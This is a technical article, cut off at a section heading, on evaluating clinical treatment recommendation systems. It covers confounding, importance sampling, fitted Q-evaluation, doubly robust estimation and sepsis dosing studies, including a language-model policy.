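# Evaluating clinical treatment recommendation systems: offline metrics, clinician review and the gap to real adoption

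## What treatment recommenders do, and why past records cannot simply score them

A treatment recommender is software that suggests a treatment, a dose or the timing of a dose for an individual patient. Other medical software estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease or to get worse. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, illustrate the difference with diabetes. A risk score can identify the people most likely to develop diabetes, but it does not show whether a drug would help them. To recommend the drug, software has to estimate how much the drug would change a person's risk, and this causal estimate is much harder to check than a risk score.

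### Repeated doses, single choices and written advice

A good deal of the research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body responds so strongly to an infection that it damages its own organs. The Global Sepsis Alliance's *2026 World Sepsis Day* (2026) cites an estimate of 166 million cases worldwide, more than three times the 48.9 million in WHO's *Sepsis* (2024). In many patients blood pressure falls so far that the organs do not get enough blood. Clinicians first give intravenous fluids and, if the pressure stays low, add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

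The right amounts of fluid and vasopressor are hard to judge. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs, and too much vasopressor is also harmful. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues international guidelines, suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. If the organs still lack blood after that, it accepts either generous or sparing use of further fluid, depending on the patient, and rates the evidence as low-certainty. Developers of sepsis recommenders hope to fill that gap in guidance with advice for individual patients.

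Such a recommender gives advice repeatedly during one hospital stay. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) divided each intensive-care stay into four-hour blocks. In each block, their algorithm chose one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, for 25 possible combinations. They used reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning sequences of decisions. Komorowski and colleagues also used it for the AI Clinician, a sepsis system they published in 2018.

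Choosing an antidepressant is closer to a single decision. PETRUSHKA, a web tool from Oxford, ranks the drugs for each patient using clinical details and the patient's view of which side effects would be hardest to live with. Doctor and patient use it together during the consultation, and it takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026).

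A newer kind of recommender writes its advice in ordinary language. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which runs inside the electronic records of Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. When a clinician finishes a field such as diagnosis or medication, the software sends the notes so far and a summary of the relevant guidelines to a general-purpose language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice the clinician may open or ignore, and red brings up a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

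### The outcome that nobody observed

Developers can score software that looks for cancer in scans by comparing its output with biopsies. Past records offer no equivalent check for a treatment recommender. Suppose the software suggests sertraline for a patient whose doctor prescribed fluoxetine, and the patient did not improve. The record contains the outcome on fluoxetine, but nobody can know what would have happened on sertraline. The unseen result of the treatment not given is called the counterfactual outcome. *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (2022) traces the name for the inability to observe it, the "fundamental problem of causal inference", to Holland in 1986.

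Doctors' past choices are not a reliable answer key for scoring a recommender. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that past treatment may have been suboptimal, whereas the labels in ordinary machine learning specify the output that developers want. A recommender that always agreed with doctors would add nothing to their decisions, and when one disagrees, the disagreement alone does not show whether its recommendation is better or worse than theirs.

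The gap grows very quickly with repeated decisions. The average stay in the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues used was 13 blocks. With 25 options in each block, a patient could in principle receive any of 25¹³ courses of treatment, or about 1.5 billion billion, and the record contains the result of only one of them.

Researchers state the problem in terms of policies. A policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment, or to probabilities over treatments. A recommender embodies a policy. So does ordinary care: the pattern of treatment choices that clinicians actually made in the records is the behaviour policy. The value of a policy is the average outcome patients would have if clinicians followed it. In symbols,

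V(π) = E[R], with patient histories arising under policy π,

where R is the total reward over one patient's history and E denotes the average. In the sepsis study the reward was zero until the end of the history, then positive if the patient survived and negative if not. The value of the behaviour policy is easy to estimate, because the records consist of histories that arose under it. For any other policy, the histories that one would want to average never took place.

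### Why sicker patients distort the comparison

Comparing past patients who got a treatment with those who did not would show whether it helps if doctors chose treatments at random, but many of their reasons for choosing a treatment also affect how the patient fares. This problem is called confounding by indication. Vandenbroucke (2008), in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, calls it intractable for the intended benefits of a treatment, since doctors give more therapy to patients with a worse prognosis. In sepsis, very sick patients may get fluids earlier and still die more often, so early fluids can look harmful, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. Even the label "septic shock" depends partly on what doctors decided to give. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, as *Sepsis-3 criteria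 in AmsterdamUMCdb* gives them, a patient has sepsis if an infection comes with a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a score of organ failure, and septic shock also requires a raised lactate level and the use of vasopressors.

The distortion can be large. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a Finnish study in which men taking diuretics appeared to die of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of men who did not. The ratio was higher, 3.17, among men who had taken low doses for a year or less before the end of follow-up. If the drugs were causing the deaths, we would expect higher death rates with longer and heavier use. It seems more likely that doctors were prescribing diuretics to men who were already seriously ill.

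Vandenbroucke thinks records are much more trustworthy on unexpected side effects, because doctors cannot base a prescription on an effect nobody foresaw. That seems right, but the exception is narrow because doctors do foresee many side effects. For example, they prefer COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, for patients at risk of stomach bleeding. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that this preference can make the drugs appear to cause the bleeding.

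### A worked example with 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 400 of the severely ill patients and 100 of the mildly ill ones.

| | Got the drug | Died | Did not get it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

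In each row above the bottom one, a smaller share of patients died with the drug than without it. The totals in the bottom row make the drug look harmful, because 33% of those who took it died and only 18% of those who did not. These totals are misleading because four fifths of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with one fifth of the untreated.

To find the value of a policy, one takes the death rate in each group under the treatment the policy would give and applies it to everyone in that group. If all 1,000 patients got the drug, 40% of the 500 severe patients and 5% of the 500 mild ones would die, which is 200 plus 25 deaths, or 22.5%. If no one got it, 250 severe and 50 mild patients would die, or 30%. Epidemiologists call this calculation standardisation. It also works for less extreme policies, such as treating only the severe patients, which would give 25% mortality,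 slightly below the 25.5% under the doctors' actual choices.

A recommender that learned from the bottom row alone would advise against the drug for everyone. Mortality would rise from 25.5% to 30%, or 45 more deaths among these 1,000 patients.

Now suppose the hospital recorded neither severity nor anything that could stand in for it. This is plausible, since *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists disease severity among the things that routine data often cover incompletely. Only the bottom row of the table is left, and the following three quite different situations would all produce it.

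| What the drug does | Deaths among severe patients, with / without | Deaths among mild patients, with / without | Who got it | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 40% / 50% | 5% / 10% | 400 severe, 100 mild | 22.5% | 30% |
| Nothing | 38% / 38% | 13% / 13% | 400 severe, 100 mild | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Harms | 33% / 18% | 33% / 18% | 250 severe, 250 mild | 33% | 18% |

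In the middle case, the group that got the drug has 152 deaths (38% of 400) plus 13 deaths (13% of 100), which again totals 165. The untreated group has 38 plus 52 deaths, for a total of 90.

The records are the same in all three situations, so any reanalysis of them must give the same answer in all three, and that answer can be right in at most one. A better algorithm would not change this, and neither would more patients. With a million records, the 33% and the 18% would be more precise, but we still could not tell which situation produced them. Hernán and Robins, in *Causal Inference* (2024), call an effect "identifiable" if, under the assumptions made, the observed data are compatible with only one value of it. The effect of this drug is not identifiable without either data on severity or an assumption to replace it.

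The records still give a range for mortality under each policy. If everyone had received the drug, the 165 deaths among the treated would still have occurred, and anywhere between none and all of the other 500 patients might have died. Mortality under "treat everyone" therefore lies between 16.5% and 66.5%. The same reasoning gives 9% to 59% for "treat no one". These ranges are too wide to rank the two policies, and narrowing them requires an assumption about how strongly the hidden factor could have influenced the doctors' decisions. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach for repeated decisions, computing the tightest bounds on a policy's value that the data and the stated assumption allow, rather than a single figure.

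### Three assumptions, and cases where they fail

Records can answer the question if three conditions hold. The first is no unmeasured confounding, which means that once the analysis accounts for everything in the records, nothing else influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Hernán and Robins imagine a heart transplant study in which surgeons prefer to operate on non-smokers and the investigators don't know this. The transplanted patients would then do better partly because fewer of them smoke. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* quotes a real example, a study of antidepressants in pregnancy by Sujan and colleagues. Their registers could not fully capture how depressed the mothers were. Comparing siblings accounted for depression that stayed constant, but not for depression that was worse in one pregnancy than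 in another.

No one can test this assumption from the records. A test would compare how treated and untreated patients would have fared on the same treatment, but the records lack that outcome for one of the groups. Investigators therefore have to rely on clinical knowledge of what drives the treatment decision. If they are wrong, they may misjudge the size of the effect, and Feuerriegel and colleagues note that the estimate can even have the wrong sign.

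Investigators can, by contrast, at least partly check overlap. It requires that similar patients in the records sometimes received each treatment that the policy recommends. If the doctors in the example had given the drug to all 500 severe patients, the table would have no 50% figure, and investigators could not work out what withholding the drug does to such patients. Gottesman and colleagues had this problem with sepsis, where their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, and the records held no comparable untreated patients to show that going without would be worse.

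These two requirements trade off against each other. Recording more about each patient makes hidden confounding less likely, but it also divides the patients into smaller groups, where all patients are more likely to have received the same treatment.

Finally, the treatments must be well defined, so that a recommendation corresponds to something specific that past patients received. "Heart transplant" covers different surgical techniques and different drugs to prevent rejection, and an average over them may not describe any one of them. In the sepsis data, researchers add up the fluid given in each four-hour block, so a litre given within minutes looks identical to a litre given over four hours. Similarly, the top level of vasopressor covers the highest quarter of doses, some far higher than others. A clinician told to use "the top level" would still have to pick a dose, and the estimated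 benefit would be for the mix of doses that earlier doctors chose. Researchers also normally assume that treating one patient does not alter another's outcome. This is doubtful for antibiotics, since heavy use on a ward can breed resistant bacteria that infect other people.

Randomisation deals with the first two problems by design, and a detailed protocol deals with much of the third. PETRUSHKA's developers therefore compared drugs using randomised trials rather than patient records. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes how they used the records of 187,757 English patients on fluoxetine to predict how severe a given patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on that drug. They then added the difference between fluoxetine and each alternative, which they estimated from 130 trials with about 40,000 participants.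 This approach assumes that the differences found in trials carry over to ordinary patients, but that is a milder assumption than comparing drugs from records would require. Sepsis researchers cannot easily copy it, because no set of trials covers the thousands of possible dose sequences.

### Better advice, changed decisions and healthier patients

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's value would show only whether the advice would be better than current practice if clinicians followed it. A hospital also needs to know whether clinicians do follow it and whether patients end up healthier.

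The invented drug shows how much the answers can differ. Advice to treat everyone would save 30 lives per 1,000 patients if clinicians always followed it. Doctors would have given the drug to 500 of these patients anyway. Among the other 500, the advice would save 10 of the 100 severe patients and 20 of the 400 mild ones. If clinicians accept it for half of those mild patients and reject it for all of the severe ones, perhaps because they see some reason for caution, it saves only 10 lives, and mortality falls from 25.5% to 24.5%. A randomised trial with the usual statistical settings would need about 3,200 patients in each arm to detect the full benefit, and about 29,000 to detect the reduced one. A trial of ordinary size would probably find no significant difference, and researchers could not tell from that result whether the advice was poor or clinicians had mostly declined it.

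Clinicians may also follow advice, and make what reviewers regard as better decisions, without any measurable change in patients' outcomes. At Penda's clinics, Korom and colleagues found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult but no significant difference in how many patients later reported not feeling better. A later randomised trial in Kenya showed the same pattern, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so avoiding an error often makes no difference that a follow-up call can detect.

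## How a recommender's value is estimated from past records

Developers usually score a recommender on past records before any clinician sees its advice. The easiest score to compute is accuracy, the share of past decisions in which the software picks the same treatment as the clinician. Off-policy evaluation uses records of treatments chosen by clinicians to estimate how patients would have fared if the recommender had chosen instead.

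### Accuracy rewards imitation

To measure accuracy, developers hold back some records, have the software predict the treatment in each one and count the matches. Software trained for this score learns to imitate clinicians. In *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, Weisenthal (2025) writes out the training objective, which is to bring the software's treatment probabilities as close as possible to those of the clinicians in the data. The objective does not include the patient's outcome. Weisenthal imagines a community where doctors prescribe statins purely by cholesterol level. Software could copy these doctors perfectly, and it would score just as well even if the statins prevented no heart attacks.

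In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors gave the drug to 400 of the 500 severely ill patients and 100 of the 500 mildly ill patients. The drug lowered mortality in both groups.

| Policy | Agreement with the doctors | Mortality under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only the severe | 80% | 25% |
| Treat everyone | 50% | 22.5% |
| Treat no one | 50% | 30% |
| Treat only the mild | 20% | 27.5% |

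A developer who chose the policy with the highest accuracy would treat only the severe patients, although treating everyone would save 25 more lives. Treating everyone and treating no one also have the same accuracy, even though they differ by 75 deaths.

Imitating clinicians is still useful. Weisenthal accepts that departing from standard practice can cause trouble in medicine, and the next method requires a good model of what clinicians tend to do.

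### Importance sampling

Some past patients received the treatment that the new policy would have given them. Their outcomes are direct evidence about the policy, but doctors chose who got the treatment, so these patients are not typical. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each patient's outcome. The weight is the probability that the new policy would give the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would give it to someone in the same condition.

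Under the policy "treat everyone", the first probability is 1 for patients who got the drug and 0 for the rest. Doctors treated 80% of the severe patients, so each treated severe patient has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. They treated 20% of the mild ones, which gives a weight of 5. Among the treated, 160 severe patients and 5 mild ones died, so the estimated mortality is

(160/0.8 + 5/0.2) / 1,000 = (200 + 25) / 1,000 = 22.5%.

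Standardisation gives the same figure. In effect, the 400 treated severe patients represent all 500 severe patients, and the 100 treated mild patients represent all 500 mild patients.

When there are several decisions, each has its own ratio, and the weight is their product:

V̂(π) = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ, where wₙ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ).

Here N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the outcome of patient n, sₜ is that patient's recorded condition at step t, aₜ is the treatment at that step, and b is the behaviour policy. The sum runs over patients and the product over steps. In a simple randomised trial with two equal arms, every denominator is 0.5.

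The method needs no model of how the disease responds to treatment. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many datasets, if the doctors' probabilities are correct, there is overlap and nothing unmeasured confounds the comparison. Its weakness is high variance, as Jiang and Li (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Even in the simple example, one more death among the treated mild patients would raise the estimate by half a percentage point, four times as much as one more death among the treated severe patients.

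Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V̂(π) = Σ wₙRₙ / Σ wₙ.

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000, so the weighted and unweighted estimates are the same. Over long treatment courses, the sum can be far from N, and the unweighted estimate can then fall outside the range of possible outcomes. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, but their unweighted estimates for a learned sepsis policy were many orders of magnitude outside that range. The weighted estimate always stays within the range because it is an average of observed outcomes.

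The weighted estimator has some bias, which shrinks as the data grow. With only one usable patient, it returns that patient's outcome, whatever the weight. Gottesman and colleagues therefore took the absurd unweighted estimates as a reason to distrust the weighted ones too, because both depend on the same few patients.

### How long treatment courses use up the data

Suppose a policy always names one treatment, and clinicians match it half the time at each of ten steps. They match it at all ten steps with probability (1/2)¹⁰, so only about 1 patient history in 1,024 gets any weight, or roughly four in a cohort of 3,855 patients. If clinicians matched the policy 80% of the time at each step, about 414 patients would remain, and at 90% about 1,344.

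Fewer patient histories can be used when the only reward comes at the end, as with survival in sepsis, because a history counts only if every decision matches the recommender's. When each step has its own reward, such as a diabetic patient's glucose staying in range, analysts can weight that reward by only the decisions that came before it.

Analysts describe the loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information:

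ESS = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ².

In the 1,000-patient example, 400 of the 500 treated patients have a weight of 1.25 and 100 have a weight of 5, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 3,125, or 320, even for a single decision with good overlap. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of a Korean stroke registry, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients and mentions 10% of the cohort as a common minimum.

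Gottesman and colleagues tested their sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, of whom only 25 on average had a weight above zero. They called this count the effective sample size, though it is a generous measure because the formula above gives a lower number whenever the remaining weights are unequal. Even the single-treatment policy closest to ordinary practice, which always gives the dose that doctors most often chose for patients in that condition, left only 167 patients with a weight above zero. In their later guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues judged the evidence in the cohort to be worth "only a few dozen" patients, and concluded that such data are better for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

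The remaining patients also had unusually short stays. Those who matched the learned policy stayed for 3.7 four-hour blocks on average, compared with 13 in the whole cohort, because a shorter stay includes fewer decisions that could differ from the policy's. This kind of selection can make a poor policy look good. When Gottesman and colleagues compared four policies using a form of weighted importance sampling, the policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored highest. Its estimate could draw only on patients who had received neither, and most of them were at low risk and had not needed either treatment.

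A common remedy is to "soften" the policy, as the developers of the AI Clinician did. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method, which gives the recommended treatment 99% probability and spreads the remaining 1% over the other options. Every patient then has a weight above zero, but the effective sample size may still be small. In the ten-step case, if doctors spread their other choices evenly over 24 alternatives, it rises only from about 4 to about 5. Spreading 10% instead of 1% raises it to about 27, but the estimate is then for a policy that gives a treatment other than the recommended one a tenth of the time.

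Recommending several treatments and letting the clinician choose helps more. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) built policies from the few treatments that doctors most often chose for similar patients, keeping the doctors' relative preferences among them. If three treatments cover 80% of past choices at each of ten steps, about 414 of 3,855 patients match the policy at every step, and all have equal weight. In data on rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, Matsson and colleagues estimated that such policies did better on average than current practice, while their estimates for policies from reinforcement learning varied too much to be of much use. The drawback is that a policy limited to common choices cannot depart very far from what doctors already do.

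Other researchers avoid the long product by estimating how much more often each patient condition would arise under the new policy than it did under the doctors', and weighting individual steps by that ratio. This is called marginalised importance sampling, and the ratios are hard to learn. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a correction that cut the average error in a policy's value from 2.99 to 0.710 on D4RL, a benchmark with no medical data.

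### Estimating what the doctors would have done

Hospital records contain the doctors' choices but not the probabilities of those choices, so analysts have to estimate them with a model. The model must be calibrated, meaning that when it gives a treatment a probability of 30%, doctors should choose that treatment for about 30% of such patients. A model can be good at identifying the most likely treatment and still be poorly calibrated. Its errors also compound across steps. If the true probability is 0.50 at each step and the model estimates 0.44, each ratio is 14% too large, and after ten steps the weight is 3.6 times its correct value.

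Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured how errors in the behaviour policy's estimated probabilities affect the estimated value. They began with a simulated 15-step navigation task, where they knew the true probabilities. An average error of 0.06 in those probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50%.

One study compared several models of doctors' dosing using sepsis records. It measured error as the share of probability that would have to move between doses for the model's distribution to match the doctors'. For the least ill patients, the error was 0.21 with a neural network and 0.13 with a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up similar past patients and counts the doses they received. For the most severely ill, it was 0.43 and 0.20. The neural network was therefore least accurate for the patients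 whose treatment matters most, probably because there were fewer of them to learn from.

This comparison may favour the nearest-neighbour model, since Raghu and colleagues also used nearest neighbours to define the doctors' true distribution. In a second test without that problem, they split the patients into two groups, treated one group's care as the "new" policy, estimated its value from the other group's records and compared the estimate with the first group's actual outcomes. When they split the patients at random, weighted importance sampling had a mean squared error of 2.48 with the nearest-neighbour model and 4.04 with the neural network. When they made the groups differ in vasopressor use, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

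*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that using probabilities estimated from the same dataset often gives a smaller error than using the true ones, because the estimates correct for chance imbalances. Suppose doctors in the drug example treat mild patients with probability 0.25, but by chance treated only 100 of these 500. Dividing by 0.25 would make those 100 patients count as 400, while dividing by the observed rate of 0.2 makes them count as all 500.

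The model must also include every variable that drove the doctors' decisions, even those the finished software may not use. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, give the example of a tool that learns from records with socioeconomic details but, to prevent discrimination, cannot take them as input once in service. They show that dropping such variables from the whole analysis generally biases the estimate, because the doctors' probabilities in the denominator no longer reflect how doctors decided.

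Merging different kinds of patients into one category can do similar harm. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) shows that, for a single decision, merging is safe only if the patients in a category would all have had the same weight for a given treatment. Treated patients in the drug example have weights of 1.25 and 5, so a dataset that combines severe and mild patients cannot yield the value of "treat everyone", no matter how many records it has. If doctors had treated half of each group, both weights would be 2 and merging the groups would do no harm.

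### Fitted Q-evaluation

Instead of searching for whole histories that match, fitted Q-evaluation learns a model of outcomes and works backwards from the last decision. The model estimates Q(s, a), the average total reward if a patient in condition s gets treatment a now and the new policy decides everything afterwards. V(s) is the average of Q over the treatments that the policy might choose:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′) | s, a], V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a).

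Here, r is the reward at this step, s′ is the patient's next condition, and γ is a discount, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less. The policy's estimated value is the average of V over the patients' starting conditions.

Suppose a treatment course has two blocks. The analyst starts with the second and finds that, under the treatment the policy would give there, mortality is 10% for patients with normal blood pressure and 40% for those with low pressure. In the first block, 70% of the patients who got fluid went on to have normal pressure and 30% low pressure, so their expected mortality is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%. Patients who got no fluid split evenly between the two conditions, so their expected mortality is 25%. If the policy gives fluid in the first block, its estimated mortality is 19%.

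No single patient in the data needs to have followed the policy in both blocks. The figures for the two blocks can come from different patients, so the method uses far more of the data than importance sampling does, and its estimates vary much less. But it works only if the recorded condition captures everything about the patient's past that affects what happens next. If large amounts of fluid restored a patient's blood pressure but also damaged the lungs, that patient may face a higher risk than the 10% for "normal pressure".

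Real patients differ in dozens of measurements, so the analyst has to use a statistical model instead of a small table. The model produces an estimate even for treatments that doctors almost never gave to similar patients, where it has to extrapolate. Jiang and Li consider this the main weakness of the approach, because the analyst generally cannot tell from the data how large the resulting bias is.

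A related method learns a model of how patients' conditions change and then simulates the policy with it. Gottesman and colleagues found a case where this was far too optimistic. Under their scoring, doctors' actual care had a value of about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 50 if stays were of the usual length. The simulation valued the learned policy at about 70, which would require both no deaths and much shorter stays.

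### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct the model's errors. For one decision, it averages the following quantity over patients:

V̂(s) + w [r − Q̂(s, a)].

The part in square brackets is the difference between what happened to the patient and what the model predicted. Suppose a model fitted to the drug example ignores severity and predicts 33% mortality for everyone who gets the drug, or 330 deaths under "treat everyone". Among the 400 treated severe patients, it predicts 132 deaths, but 160 occurred, and dividing the extra 28 by 0.8 adds 35. Among the 100 treated mild patients, it predicts 33 deaths, but only 5 occurred, and dividing the shortfall of 28 by 0.2 subtracts 140. The corrected total is 330 + 35 − 140, or 225 deaths, which is the right answer.

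The estimate is also correct when the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong. If the weights ignore severity and put the doctors' probability at 0.5 for everyone, the model's errors in each group still add up to zero, so the correction leaves its prediction unchanged.

| | Outcome model uses severity | Outcome model ignores severity |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights use severity** | 22.5% | 22.5% |
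| **Weights ignore severity** | 22.5% | 33% |

The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it has these two chances to be right. It does not protect against hidden confounding, so if the hospital never recorded severity, both fail and the estimator returns the misleading 33%.

Jiang and Li extended the method to repeated decisions by applying the same correction at every step, starting from the last:

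V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γV_DR(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)],

where ρₜ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step t. They proved that the estimate is unbiased if the doctors' probabilities are known and the outcome model comes from separate data. The better the outcome model, the lower the variance. Even a perfect outcome model leaves some variance, however, because patients in the same condition on the same treatment still fare differently by chance, and the weights magnify those differences.

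Kim and colleagues use cross-fitting to keep the data for fitting the models separate from the data for estimating the policy's value, while still using every patient for both. They divide patients into groups, fit both models on all groups but one, compute the corrected estimates for patients in the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. The average of these estimates is the policy's estimated value, and their spread gives a confidence interval. The interval accounts for sampling error and is valid only if both models are accurate enough and the causal assumptions hold.

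With few matching patients, the correction is too noisy to remove the outcome model's bias. Gottesman and colleagues saw this in their sepsis data, where a weighted doubly robust estimator suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors', but the advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without an outcome model. Raghu and colleagues likewise found that the choice of behaviour model barely changed their doubly robust estimates, because the outcome model dominated them.

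### Which method picks the best policy?

Developers usually train dozens of policies with different settings and use off-policy evaluation to choose among them. Tang and Wiens tested how well this works in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value. Each simulated patient had four vital signs, with or without diabetes, and could receive any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They trained 96 policies, scored them on 10,000 simulated histories with random treatments, and compared the resulting ranking with the true one. They did this ten times.

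Fitted Q-evaluation did best, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Weighted importance sampling reached 0.74 and the simulated-world method 0.66. The doubly robust estimator was the lowest of the four at 0.64, below both methods it combines. Its theoretical guarantees are a poor guide to how it performs with limited data and imperfect models. Scores that the learning algorithm produces during training were much worse, with correlations below 0.3.

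The simulated-world method consistently underestimated the value of policies here, but it greatly overestimated the value of Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policy, so analysts cannot correct its estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

Fitted Q-evaluation is slow because it needs a new series of models for every policy. Tang and Wiens used weighted importance sampling to narrow 96 policies to 24, then used fitted Q-evaluation to choose among those. This worked as well as or better than running fitted Q-evaluation on all 96. Whichever method they used, at least one of the five policies it scored highest was nearly always about as good as the best of the 96.

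These are favourable conditions. Treatment in the main experiment was random, so there was no confounding and every treatment was common in every condition. The simulator also had no missing or noisy measurements, and no history lasted more than 20 steps. When Tang and Wiens replaced random treatment with near-optimal care that seldom varied, which is closer to how doctors behave, the choices tended to get slightly worse. With hospital records, the correlation would probably be lower than 0.89. A good ranking also does not show that the top-ranked policy is better than current care. If all 96 policies were worse than the doctors, a perfect ranking would still place the least bad one first.

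Many researchers now report several estimates side by side. For example, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) gives four for each policy: a simulated-world estimate, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. Disagreement among the estimates is a useful warning, but they can also agree because they are all wrong for the same reason. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises treating agreement as a diagnostic without ignoring the assumptions the methods share. Studies show little consistency in which methods they use, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of the field, calls for a standard benchmark.

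### Advice from language models

All the methods above require knowing which treatment the policy would choose for each past patient, or with what probability. A language model that writes free text does not provide this. It can phrase the same advice in countless ways. For example, "Start noradrenaline at a low dose" and "begin a gentle vasopressor infusion" may mean the same thing. To find the probability of that advice, one would have to add up the probabilities of every phrasing. Some answers will also be too vague to match any recorded dose. Asking the model the same question many times and sorting the answers gives only approximate probabilities, which are poor for rare recommendations.

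Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* by restricting what the model can write. They trained a small language model to take a patient's measurements and output two digits from 0 to 4, one for the vasopressor level and one for the fluid level. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Pei and colleagues keep only the probabilities of the five allowed digits and rescale them to add up to 1. They do this once for the vasopressor level, then for the fluid level after each possible vasopressor level. Multiplying each vasopressor probability by the fluid probabilities that follow it gives an exact probability for each of the 25 combinations.

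So far the model only imitates doctors. To bring in outcomes, Pei and colleagues draw eight suggestions from it and let a separate model, trained on survival, rank them. The system recommends the highest-ranked one. They can calculate the probabilities of this final choice exactly too:

P(a) = F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸.

F(a) is the chance that a single suggestion ranks no higher than treatment a, and F⁻(a) is the chance that it ranks strictly lower. If the language model gives the top-ranked treatment a probability of 20%, the system recommends it with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Another language model writes an explanation after the system has made its recommendation, so the wording cannot affect the dose.

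On 500 held-out patients, with survival scored as +1 and death as −1, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the system and 0.667 for the doctors, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Taken at face value, and allowing for the slight discount on later outcomes, the system's estimate would imply a mortality of roughly 2%, compared with the actual 15%. Pei and colleagues do not present the result as a fall in mortality.

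The weights are a good reason to doubt the doubly robust estimate that the system was better. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and by the end of the histories one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues also capped extreme ratios, and 47% of all steps hit the cap. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured the system, but this is not independent support because the doubly robust estimate relies on the same fitted models. For a policy of random doses, fitted Q-evaluation gave 0.395, while the doubly robust estimate was −1.498, which is worse than if every patient had died.

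When Pei and colleagues replaced the language model with an ordinary neural network that only imitated doctors, the effective sample size was still only 2.46, so the language model was not the cause of the tiny sample. Small differences between the network's probabilities and those of the estimated behaviour policy multiplied over the treatment course until almost no patients counted towards the estimate. The network also gained about as much from the ranking step as the language model had, so the benefit, if real, came from the ranking.

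Pei and colleagues then tried the system on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing. There they evaluated only the vasopressor dose, and blended the policy with the doctors' own until the weights were reasonably even. Blending makes the estimate more trustworthy but also brings the policy closer to ordinary care. The estimated advantage over the doctors was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

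## Sepsis studies based on past records, and what re-analysis found

Outside researchers have re-examined sepsis dosing more than any other task for treatment recommenders. Much of the work uses MIMIC-III, an openly available database of intensive-care patients at a Boston teaching hospital, so one group can repeat another's analysis with a single choice changed and see whether the conclusion still holds.

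### How the AI Clinician works

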